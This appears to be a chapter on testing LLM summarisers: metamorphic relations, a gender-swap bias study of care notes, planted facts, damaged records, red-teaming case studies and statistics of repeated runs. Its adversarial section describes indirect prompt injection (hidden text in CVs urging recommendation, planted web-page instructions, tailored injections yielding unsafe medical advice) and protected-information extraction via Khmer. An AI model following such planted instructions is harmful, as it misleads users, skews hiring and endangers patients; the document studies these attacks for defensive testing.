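Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand and found that about 60% were real faults and the rest were false alarms. Their paper reports the details inconsistently. The introduction gives a sample of 937 violations and a rate of around 60%, which it labels as true positives in words but as false positives in the abbreviation. The results section gives 967 violations, of which 62% were true positives. The sampling plan supports the larger sample, because they drew three violations from each of 324 combinations of model,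 task and relation, for a maximum of 972.

That average covers very different tests. According to Cho and colleagues, false alarms made up 0% to 70% of violations, depending on the relation and the task. Before sending hundreds of violations to an expert, a tester should check a few dozen from each relation and drop the relations that produce mostly false alarms.

The most common cause of false alarms was a bad change to the input. Under one relation, the answer should stay the same after a small spelling mistake, but the program that added the mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. A model that answers that question differently has not obviously made a mistake. Other changes were too small to have the predicted effect.

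Comparing outputs also caused false alarms. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the similarity score treated "unknown" and a differently worded admission of ignorance as different answers. In relation naming, 24% arose because several answers were correct. For example, a model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I could say "son" or "successor". Switching between them counts as a violation, although both are in the valid response set.

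Repeating a test does not reliably remove false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests until each had ten runs. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad input changes. A garbled question stays garbled however often the model answers it, so someone has to read a sample of the altered inputs before the test begins.

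Some relations are unsound for particular documents even when the change is made as planned. Under one relation in the catalogue, proposed for summarisation among other tasks, the output should stay equivalent after some sentences are removed. This holds for Mr Hall's note if the sentence about his daughter's visits is removed, but not if the one about his falls is. Whether a relation is sound can also depend on the form of the output. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should leave its label, "positive", unchanged. That works when there are three labels, but if the system gives a score instead, the stronger word may rightly raise it.

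### Swapping a person's gender

The most thorough use of a single relation on real documents is a study of bias. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took notes that social workers in London had written about older people and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. A fair summariser should treat the two versions alike. More formally, for every possible summary y, apart from the title and pronouns,

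P(summary = y | note about a man) = P(summary = y | same note about a woman).

The condition compares probabilities because a model may produce a different summary from the same note each time. Nobody can list every possible summary of a care note, so Rickman compared the summaries' tone and how often they used individual words and words related to themes such as health.

He excluded notes in which a swap would change more than gender, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. A language model rewrote the notes, and a script then discarded any pair whose sentences did not match in number and length. He also ran his three tools for measuring tone on the notes themselves. He dropped one that gave different scores to notes that were identical except for gender, because he could have mistaken its bias for bias in the summarisers.

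This left 617 pairs of notes. Four models summarised each version at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma did. Its summaries used about 5% more words for physical health when the note was about a man (15,065 against 14,391) and about 8% more for mental health. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair, the man's summary said he had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary for the woman with the same history said she had "health complications".

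Neither summary contains a false statement. A grader who saw only the woman's summary might mark it, and hundreds of others, as vague but acceptable. The bias appears only when someone compares the two summaries in each pair, so a system can give acceptable answers to every item and still be unfair.

A difference in a single pair is weak evidence, however. T5, a model from 2019, wrote "He is fine" about one man and described the woman in the matching note as dishevelled, with dirty clothes. Yet across all 617 notes, T5 showed no significant gender difference in how often it used words for any of the four themes. Somebody who ran only one swap might have reported a bias in T5's choice of themes that the full data do not support.

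Rickman also checked whether Gemma was adding illnesses to men's summaries or omitting them from women's. He searched the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary contained a diagnosis that was not in the note. Omission therefore explains most of the difference. He argues that this could lead to women receiving less care, which is plausible, but he did not test whether care managers would make different decisions. The models are small and date from 2024, so the result for Gemma is weak evidence about larger or newer models. Still, Gemma and Llama 3 are similar in size and date but behaved differently on the same notes, and the test was needed to find out which was fair.

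### Systems that are consistently wrong

Pure invariance tests detect only differences between outputs, so a system that makes the same mistake every time will pass them. A summariser that omits falls from summaries about both men and women would pass the gender test. It would also pass tests that reorder the paragraphs or add a sentence about the hallway. Even a broken program that wrote "This person needs some help at home" about everyone would get a perfect score.

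Cho and colleagues' data show how often this happens. They used inputs that already had labels, so they could check whether each original output was correct as well as whether the relation held:

| | Original output matches its label | Original output does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% of tests | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The original output was wrong, according to its label, in about 37% of tests. The relation still held for 27 of every 37 wrong outputs, so the metamorphic tests missed nearly three quarters of them. Some of these outputs may not have been wrong, since the labels allowed only one answer where several were valid. But the tests missed a larger share on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which has only three possible answers. There, 29% of outputs were wrong, and the relation held for 23 of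 every 29.

The method's advantage is in the 11% of tests in the table where the original output was correct but the relation failed, probably because the altered input led to a wrong output. A test with labels would have passed the original output. Cho and colleagues describe this in their introduction as 11% of failures, but it is 11% of all tests and about half of the violations. Some of these violations are false alarms.

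Directional tests can expose consistent mistakes because they require the output to follow the source. If the tester changes four falls to nine and requires the new number to appear in the summary, the broken program fails, as does a summariser that always omits falls. Both would pass if the only requirement were that the summary not contain "four". Requiring only that the two summaries differ, which is the second most common expectation in the catalogue, would catch the broken program but not every consistent mistake. For example, a summariser that doubled every number would pass by reporting eight falls and then eighteen.

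The tester can also create a small answer key by planting a fact, for example by adding "He is allergic to penicillin" to a note and requiring every summary to mention it. An expert has to agree that the allergy belongs in the summary, but a script can then insert the sentence into thousands of notes and check whether the summaries mention the allergy. Deleting facts catches unsupported claims. If a tester removes everything about follow-up from an emergency note and the summary still gives advice on when to return to hospital, the advice cannot have come from the note.

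A tester can change how serious a fact is to see whether a summariser blurs important distinctions. For example, the tester could change "a rapid heartbeat" in the inhaler report to "a heart attack". If the summary still says "heart problems", as Summary B did, a patient could not tell which of the two was reported. The original paraphrase was contested, but most readers would probably agree that a summary should distinguish them.

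*Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* (Rickman) tests whether known facts survive in summaries of long legal texts such as judges' sentencing remarks. Across six models, the summaries kept 93% of the facts in shoplifting cases and 84% in terrorism cases. Results varied widely between models. As of August 2025, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept 94% of the facts in terrorism cases and GPT-4o mini kept 72%, but in shoplifting cases they kept 95% and 93%. Most of the six models, including these two, are small and older.

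Terrorism summaries were about 90% as likely as shoplifting summaries to include any given fact (roughly 84% versus 93%). Rickman writes that they were about 40% as likely, but this misreads an odds ratio. The odds of keeping a fact are the chance of keeping it divided by the chance of omitting it, which is roughly 0.93/0.07, or 13 to 1, for shoplifting and 0.84/0.16, or 5 to 1, for terrorism. The difference looks more serious if we count omissions, because the models left out about 16% of the facts in terrorism cases, more than twice the roughly 7% they left out in shoplifting cases.

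The size of the gap also depended on how facts were matched. The figures above come from exact matching. When Rickman instead used a similarity score with a fixed cutoff, the share of facts kept in terrorism cases fell to 74%, while the share for shoplifting stayed at 93%. Anyone running such a test should read some of the disputed matches before deciding which figure to believe.

The comparison also cannot show that the type of crime caused the omissions. Texts about terrorism may be longer or contain facts that are harder to summarise, and the project does not explain how it built its cases. A metamorphic version of the test could change one thing at a time and keep the rest of the text constant. For instance, the tester might put the same warning about an offender's violence into a shoplifting case and a terrorism case of equal length, then count how often the summaries of each case keep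 it.

Planting or altering facts reveals only the consistent mistakes that the tester thought to look for. A summariser might report every fall and allergy correctly but always leave out signs that a relative is taking the person's money, and the tests would miss this unless the tester had planted such a sign. The planted sentence must also resemble the rest of the note, because the model may be more likely to report a warning that stands out than a real one buried in a long paragraph.

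Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to choose which outputs people should label, which would save labelling time. But a tester who followed only this advice would never look at the 27% of cases where the output was wrong but the relation held. It is safer to have people also check a random sample of the summaries that passed, including some from unaltered documents.

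## Testing with rare and adversarial inputs

Small changes to ordinary documents reveal little about how a summariser handles a 300-page file, a badly scanned letter, or a CV with a hidden request to praise the applicant. Testers use two methods to cover such inputs. Edge-case simulation imitates rare but honest use, such as a long file or a carelessly written one. Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make the system fail, often on the assumption that someone wants it to fail.

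Failure rates from simulation and adversarial testing mean different things. If a simulation is realistic, a high failure rate suggests that some users will run into the same failures. An adversarial tester keeps the inputs that cause failures and refines them, so the failure rate depends heavily on the tester's skill and persistence.

Testers in the Singapore pilot used simulation on ten applications and adversarial red-teaming on seven. But the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from IMDA, the government agency behind the AI Verify Foundation, uses "red teaming" for both and distinguishes benign from adversarial red teaming. A buyer told that a system passed red-teaming should ask which kind.

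### Five kinds of difficult input

The first is a long document with a critical fact buried in it. Suppose the council's file on Mr Hall, the man with four falls, is 80 pages long, and a nurse notes on page 61 that he has trouble swallowing. The tester can make copies of the file with the same note on page 2, 40 or 78 and compare how often the summaries mention it.

Long documents can also exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise web pages in several formats. With the longest format, 26% of runs ended in an error, compared with 0.7% for plain text. The researchers attribute the errors to the context window. An error alerts the user, but a system that silently dropped the last 30 pages of Mr Hall's file would still produce a fluent summary, and the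 user might not notice that anything was missing.

Sources can also contradict each other. If one source has more authority, the tester can require the summary to follow that source. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes such a test with 500 simulated patient cases, in which models had to choose between an authentic excerpt from a clinical guideline and an altered copy. The researchers had altered the copy themselves, so they knew the right answer in advance. But if a hospital letter says Mr Hall walks with a frame and his daughter's email says he can't walk at all, nobody reading the file knows which is true, so the tester might require the summary to report both.

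A summary can pick up one-sided or emotive wording from its source. To test for this, a tester could rewrite the inhaler report as a press release that calls the device "life-changing" and mentions the two withdrawals only in passing. The facts are the same, so the summary should still include the withdrawals, and it should not call the device "life-changing" unless it attributes the word to the press release.

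The expected output is less clear when the source is false as well as one-sided. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites a finding that language models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases. That is worrying in a system that gives medical advice, but a summariser that repeats a made-up diagnosis from its source is being faithful, unless the tester has decided it should also warn the reader.

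Damaged text, such as poor scans, blank fields and dates in mixed formats, is common in old records, and it is hard to say what a good summary of it should do.

Some documents contain text meant to steer the summary, often hidden from people but readable by software. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports hidden text of this kind in real CVs, theses and a book chapter. Almost all of the hidden text in the CVs asked the model to recommend the candidate, and the text in one thesis appeared to target summarisers. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that instructions planted in uploaded documents could produce biased summaries and fabricated claims on popular platforms.

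### From a harm to a confirmed failure

A tester can follow the same steps for all five kinds of input:

1. Choose the harm, such as a manager cutting Mr Hall's care because the summary left out his falls.
2. Write a few scenarios with people who know the work, such as social workers who have seen files go wrong.
3. Use scripts or a language model to generate variants of each scenario.
4. Check that each variant is realistic, and write down what an acceptable summary would contain.
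5. Run the system on each variant and on the original document.
6. Read every apparent failure and confirm it by hand.

Running the original input shows whether the difficult feature caused the failure. If the summary of Mr Hall's file omits his swallowing problem wherever the tester puts it in the file, the file's length may not be the cause.

IMDA recommends choosing testers to suit the test's aim. Subject experts understand the harm, technical experts know how attacks work, and intended users know how people will read the output. Adversarial testing needs more technical experts, while an open-ended search for unknown problems benefits from a mixture.

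Testers often have people review only some of the responses. In AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), which covers a customer-service chatbot, the testing firm expanded the customer's own prompts with ten attack methods and scored the responses automatically. Experts then reviewed only high-risk responses with low scores. This removes false alarms but misses any harmful response that the automatic scorer passed, so here too people should read a random sample of the responses that passed.

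### Damaged records at Tookitaki

Tookitaki sells software that helps banks investigate possible money laundering. Its assistant, FinMate, turns the data behind an alert into a short narrative for an investigator. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how Resaro, a testing firm, tried FinMate on 400 narrative samples. Of these, 200 were in English and varied in the number of people involved, 100 were in Mandarin, and 100 contained deliberate damage. (The pilot's main report describes the damaged items as 100 queries, but the detailed case lists them among the narrative samples.)

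Resaro damaged the data in four ways. The examples and expected outputs in this table are invented:

| Damage | Example | What an acceptable narrative might do |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in a blank field | Occupation: "qqqq" | Report that the occupation is missing |
| Typing or format errors | Customer: "Jhon Tan" | Repeat the name as recorded, or flag a likely misspelling |
| Impossible or inconsistent numbers | Age: −34 | Flag the age as impossible |
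| Wrong or non-existent categories | A bakery listed as a law firm | Repeat the category, unless another field contradicts it |

Resaro scored narratives by comparing their facts with the known facts of the case. When a record is damaged, the score depends on whether the tester treats the original or the damaged value as the known fact. If the tester expects "John Tan", a narrative that copies "Jhon Tan" from the record fails. If the tester expects "Jhon Tan", a narrative that corrects the spelling without noting the change fails. In a money-laundering case this may be the right verdict, since Jhon Tan could be a different person. One lesson from the test was that a system needs explicit instructions for handling anomalies. Graders could use the same instructions to decide what to accept.

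The work took Tookitaki's staff about 30 hours and Resaro's about 120. They had no real client data, so they invented the alerts, and they struggled to make them both realistic and representative of edge cases. The partners published no failure rates, and any such rates would have applied only to FinMate. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same language model could pass or fail hallucination tests in different systems, depending on the prompt and the subject.

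### Two separate tests at Changi Airport

Singapore's Changi Airport has a chatbot, AskMax, that answers travellers' questions. It is not mainly a summariser, but it clearly illustrates the difference between the two kinds of test because its operator commissioned them from different firms. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes both.

Guardrails AI ran the simulation. With help from the airport's business staff, it created personas of typical users and generated about 100 conversations on each topic. One automated judge split the chatbot's answers into separate claims and compared them with the airport's own information. Two others checked for toxic language and for refusals to answer reasonable questions. The firm adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until their verdicts matched the airport's criteria, and people reviewed a sample from every topic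 by hand.

The partners changed their priorities midway, when the conversations revealed unexpected recurring patterns. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), an airport vice president says the simulation helped identify overlooked or under-tested cases. This is a customer's endorsement on the vendor's website, without numbers, but finding such cases is the purpose of a simulation.

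PRISM Eval ran the adversarial test with a tool that sent AskMax about 27,000 prompts and refined them based on the answers. The prompts were designed to elicit six kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and help with crime. A model judge scored each answer from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

The test used 27,000 prompts to try to elicit harmful content from AskMax, the airport's chatbot. It did not measure factual accuracy, so the results could not show whether AskMax sends passengers to the wrong terminal. The partners also found no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, so they judged the results against the airport's own expectations.

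### How often hostile text works

Khodayari and colleagues tested summarisers on hostile instructions planted in real web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller sources for phrases typical of such instructions, then reviewed the matches to remove harmless ones such as tutorials. They picked 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and had 13 models summarise every page in four formats. They inspected all 5,200 runs by hand and counted an attack as successful if the model followed the planted instruction instead of the request for a summary.

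The attacks succeeded in 3.9% of runs when the models received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its underlying code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the web server's complete response. Attacks probably succeeded more often in plain text because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that some of its text was hidden. The small models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of the instructions in plain text.

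Khodayari and colleagues warn that low rates do not prove resistance, because many runs on the longer formats ended in errors before the model produced a summary. But excluding those runs raises the rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4% for the page's code, and from 0.2% to about 0.3% for the complete response. The errors explain little of the gap, unless the failed runs would have been much more vulnerable than the others. In six runs, a model flagged the planted instruction but still followed it, so a warning in the output does not mean the summary is safe.

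Attacks succeeded far more often in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025). Verma and Yadav built about 140 pairs of web pages that differed only in a hidden instruction. They judged the summaries themselves and found that the instruction influenced Llama 4 Scout's summaries of 29% of the altered pages and Gemma 9B's summaries of 16%. In one case, a hidden request to write like a pirate turned a neutral summary of customer reviews into pirate talk.

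Verma and Yadav's results also show why people need to confirm failures. For each model, they measured how similar in meaning its summaries of the clean and altered pages were. The average similarity was 0.70 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, although the hidden text influenced Llama almost twice as often. A tester who relied on this score would have thought the two models equally resistant to the hidden text.

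*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports the highest rate, though on a different task. The researchers tailored the hostile text to the patient's situation or backed it with invented evidence, and commercial models gave the unsafe advice it called for in 94% of trials.

| Study | Task | Hostile text | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
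| Khodayari and colleagues | Summarising web pages | Found on real pages | 0.2% to 3.9%, by format |
| Verma and Yadav | Summarising web pages | Written for the study | 16% and 29% |
| Medical advice study | Advising patients | Written for the study and tailored to the case | 94% |

The models, tasks and definitions of success differ, so the table doesn't show how much of the range comes from the hostile text itself. Still, much of the text found on real pages was crude. The most common instruction was to produce random numbers instead of a summary, which a reader would notice. An attacker who wanted the inhaler's side effects left out would probably take more care, and the reader would have no reason to suspect anything.

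None of these percentages is an error rate for ordinary use. In their main collection, Khodayari and colleagues found hostile text on 9,676 pages out of about 1.2 billion. If somebody summarised random pages from that collection as plain text, and 3.9% of the hostile ones succeeded, the share of summaries that followed a planted instruction would be

(9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000) × 0.039 ≈ 3 in 10 million.

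The search relied on known phrases, so it missed some hostile pages and the true share is probably higher. The share would also be much higher where people have a motive to add hostile text. If 1 in 100 CVs sent to a recruiter contained such text, it would affect about 4 summaries in 10,000 at the same success rate. A tester who wants an overall error rate therefore has to weight ordinary and hostile inputs by how often each occurs.

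### What a search can prove

One confirmed failure proves that the system can fail in that way. A good average score doesn't refute this, though the vendor may be able to show that the failure is rare or that a newer version fixes it.

A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some, because the testers may have stopped too early or looked in the wrong place. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) compares attempts to make an AI system reveal protected information in two languages. Succeeding in English took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. A team that tested only in English and stopped after an hour could truthfully have reported finding no failures.

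IMDA suggests using at least 30 to 50 prompts to test a narrow topic. But if 1% of inputs cause a failure, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 random prompts will trigger one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

Published advice on rarer failures can be badly wrong. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, and IMDA's guidance repeats the figure. But the chance that 10,000 random prompts produce at least one such failure is only

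1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. This calculation assumes that the tester draws prompts at random from ordinary use, which adversarial testers don't do. Ten thousand rewordings of one attack may reveal less than a hundred different attacks would.

Anyone who reports a search that found no failures should state who searched, for how long, in which languages, with how many inputs of each kind, and which harms went untested. If the testers did find failures, they can also report how much effort each one took. PRISM Eval, for example, reports the average number of steps its tool needs to elicit a harmful answer. Measuring effort is often more informative than measuring the share of prompts that succeeded, since a real attacker can keep trying.

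### Items that every summary would fail

A tester looking for failures can manufacture them by choosing items on which graders could fault any answer. For example, the accounts of whether Mr Hall can walk conflict. A grader could call a summary confusing if it reports both accounts, dismissive of the daughter if it follows the hospital letter, and vague if it says his mobility is uncertain. If a summary fails whenever some reasonable reader would object to it, no summary of these accounts can pass.

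An answer belongs to the valid response set if even one reasonable reading supports it, but this grader accepts only answers that are correct under every reading. A contested item may have no such answer, in which case every system fails, as would a careful human. For example, a test made only of the GPT-5 sentences that Ding and colleagues classed as disputed would give an error rate of 100% if the grader counted disputed sentences as errors and 0% if it did not. A buyer could not learn from either figure how well GPT-5 handles difficult documents.

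Testers can easily find cases where the correct answer is disputed. In AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025), the testers of a workplace assistant report that models often drew conclusions instead of quoting their sources, and that the boundary between valuable inference and hallucination was slim. An automated search can make the problem worse if it keeps refining inputs until a model judge reports a failure. It may end up with inputs on which the judge is wrong or readers disagree, because these can be easier to find than clear mistakes.

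One safeguard is to write a passing summary for every item before the test begins and have someone else check that it would pass. For a record with an age of −34, "the recorded age is impossible" would pass. If a record lists a bakery as a law firm and contains nothing to contradict that, no summary of it can pass when the expected answer is "bakery", so the tester should change the expected answer or drop the item.

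The tester can also have a competent person summarise some of the difficult documents, then mix those summaries with the system's before grading. If graders who don't know who wrote each summary fail the human ones as often as the system's, the documents or the grading rules may be the problem, and the failure rate is poor evidence against the system.

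## Repeating the test to separate chance from real differences

Suppose a team tests a summariser on 100 care notes and finds 10 wrong summaries. The vendor rewrites the prompt, and the team runs the same notes again and finds 6 wrong summaries. The new prompt may be better, but a language model's output is partly random, so the number could have fallen even with the old prompt.

### What can vary between two runs

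Two runs of one test can differ because of the document, the wording of the instruction, the model's random sampling, the model version or the grader. To measure the effect of one of these, the tester changes it and keeps the others fixed:

| Source of variation | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing, since the system just summarises the same note again | Note, instruction, version, grader |
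| Document | A different note from the same council | Instruction, version, grader |
| Wording of the instruction | "Summarise the main points briefly" becomes "Give a short summary of the key points" | Notes, version, grader |
| Model version | A newer release replaces the old one | Notes, instruction, grader |
| Grader | A second person grades the existing summaries | The summaries |

Random sampling affects every comparison in the table except the one between graders, because graders can all mark the same saved summaries. Testers who compare two wordings therefore need to run each one several times, as they do when they alter a document.

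Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to reduce variation between runs, unless the tester wants to study the model at the new setting, because doing so changes how the model behaves. The variation may also remain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites research in which accuracy still varied at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine points, because of the computing infrastructure.

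Providers can also update a model without telling anyone. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* ran each medical case once, in February 2026. The researchers decided against adding repeats months later because any difference might have come from an update. Doing all the runs within a few days and recording the model version is safer.

Changing one thing at a time can miss combinations, such as a wording that works on one-page notes but fails on 80-page files. Messing recommends a small pilot that tries every combination of a few documents, wordings and graders to find out which causes the most variation. Sometimes it is the grader. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts on several qualities, and on average only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts.

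The amount of random variation depends on the model and the task. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), models attempted the same eight programming contests three times. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in one run and about 1,500 in the other two, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1,919 and 1,948. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the answers' average similarity was 0.92 for the paper's publication details and 0.66 across all the questions. The overall average was lower because answers to open-ended questions, which are closer to summaries, varied more.

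### New documents or more runs

Some documents are harder to summarise than others, so each has its own probability of producing a wrong summary. The variance of these probabilities is the between-document variance, σ_b². The verdict on a single document can also change from run to run, and the average size of this variation is the within-document variance, σ_w². If a tester runs n documents k times each, Miller shows that

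variance of the average score = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk).

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured error rate and the true rate for documents of that kind.

Suppose one care note in six is difficult. The system gets a difficult note wrong in 60% of runs and never gets an easy one wrong, so its overall error rate is 10%. The between-document variance is 0.05 and the within-document variance is 0.04.

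| Test | Summaries to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 notes, one run each | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 notes, ten runs each | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 200 notes, one run each | 200 | 2.1 points |

Doubling the number of notes reduces the standard error more than running each note ten times, and requires grading a fifth as many summaries. Even unlimited runs of the 100 notes would leave a standard error of 2.2 points, because the tester may by chance have picked too many or too few difficult notes.

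Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by having 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so repeats had little variation to average out. Results for summaries may differ, since the study used a low temperature and an automatic judge checked the code.

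A tester can estimate both variances with a pilot that runs each document twice. The within-document variance is half the share of documents that get different verdicts on the two runs, so if 8% of documents get different verdicts, it is 0.04. If the error rate is 10%, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the between-document variance is the remaining 0.05.

Repeats become more worthwhile when new documents are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per document that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

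k = √[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (cost of a new document ÷ cost of another run)]

Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to list the critical facts in a new note and 5 minutes to check each summary against the list. The formula gives √(0.8 × 6) ≈ 2.2, or about two runs per note. In 40 hours, the expert could grade two summaries for each of 60 notes, with a standard error of 3.4 points. In the same time, grading one summary for each of 68 notes would give a standard error of 3.6 points, and grading ten for each of 30 notes would give 4.2.

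Ten runs of 100 notes do not amount to 1,000 independent cases, because all ten runs of a note share its difficulty. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 0.9 points instead of 2.3. If a single note were run 1,000 times, the error rate would be about 60% for a difficult note and zero for an easy one, and we would learn little about other notes from either figure. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling runs this way made the range of uncertainty for new problems about half as wide as it should have been. The remedy is to average the runs of each note first and calculate the standard error from those averages.

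Different documents can also be too alike to count as independent, for instance if one social worker wrote 30 of the notes. Miller gives the example of a reading test with several questions per passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that even the usual corrections understate the uncertainty if the documents come from only a few sources. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) says that ranges based on standard errors can mislead when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. These ranges are also a poor basis for claims about very rare failures.

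Repeats are much more useful when the documents are fixed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the items in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. If the team wants to know only how the system performs on its own 100 notes, the variance between documents no longer adds to the standard error, and ten runs of each note reduce that error to 0.6 points.

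The team comparing two prompts benefits in a similar way from running both on the same notes. If it ignored this pairing, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.2 points, so a drop from 10% to 6% could easily be luck. In the best case, the same notes are difficult under both prompts, so most of the between-document variance cancels and the standard error falls to about 2.8 points with one run per note and 0.9 with ten. A 4-point drop that persisted over ten runs would then be hard to attribute to chance. But if the new prompt improves results on some notes and worsens them on others, the team also needs more notes to know whether it helps overall.

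### Rewording the instruction

A tester should try a range of wordings when each user types their own request, because the wording will vary in ordinary use. If a hospital always uses the same prompt, the error rate under that prompt is the one that matters, and testing other wordings mainly shows how risky it would be to edit the prompt.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to decide how many wordings are enough:

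1. Choose an acceptable error and a confidence level. They suggest one percentage point and 90%.
2. Define a set of rewordings that keep the meaning of the instruction.
3. Run a cheap model on a large number of them, such as 100. Then find the smallest number of wordings whose average and variance nearly always fall within the acceptable error of the values for all 100.
4. Test every model on that many randomly chosen wordings, and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

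The number needed varied with the model and the dataset. The method treats the 100 wordings as if they were all the possible ones, so a sample of all 100 would match them perfectly by definition. If the number needed is close to 100, the tester should try a larger set. For summaries, the method is practical only with an automatic grader, because running 100 notes with 100 wordings produces 10,000 summaries.

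*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a framework from the chip company NVIDIA, tested open models with ten ordinary wordings of the same request. The abstract reports that rewording changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, by up to 10%. The detailed results show changes of 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model, even without one wording that lowered every model's accuracy. The paper left out summarisation because consistency is more subjective there.

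Studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how much wording matters. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that changes that preserved the meaning of a question accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. Messing found that prompt wording explained only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings.

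Much of this gap probably comes from what Romanou and colleagues changed and how they calculated their figure. They included typing errors, stray spaces and added text as well as paraphrases. Across six multiple-choice tests, the worst changes to individual words, such as typing errors, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. They also ran each version only once, so their figure for wording includes variation from random sampling, and they describe it as an upper bound. They divided by the variance of individual answers, whereas Messing divided by the variance of the average score.

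Rigid scoring can make a model look more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity arises because simple scoring rules mark correct answers as wrong when they are phrased unexpectedly. Scores and rankings were more stable when a model judged the answers. But a lenient judge could also hide real changes. When a new wording appears to raise a summariser's error rate, someone should therefore read the summaries before concluding that the prompt is the cause.

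### What disagreement between runs can reveal

If a summariser gives different accounts of the same fact in different runs, it may be making something up. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a test. They ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

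−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and rises as they spread over more groups.

Longer texts need an extra step because two good passages may cover different topics. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography that GPT-4 had written into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much the answers to those questions varied. The same step would suit summaries, which can select different facts without contradicting each other.

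In the main experiments, which used short questions, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, while a measure based on the exact words scored 0.69. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tested are now old, and the questions came without a source text, which a summarising task would include.

Variation in meaning does not always indicate an error. Suppose a system summarises the inhaler report ten times. Six summaries say that patients used the inhaler twice a day and four say once a day, although the report doesn't mention how often they used it. Six summaries also say "heart problems" and four say "a rapid heartbeat". If the grouping treats these two phrases as different in meaning, the semantic entropy is the same for both disagreements:

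−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

But the statements about frequency are unsupported claims, while the choice between "heart problems" and "a rapid heartbeat" is a contested paraphrase. The score can also rise when answers differ only in how much detail they give. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method wrongly flagged answers because some gave the full date a television service began and others gave only the year.

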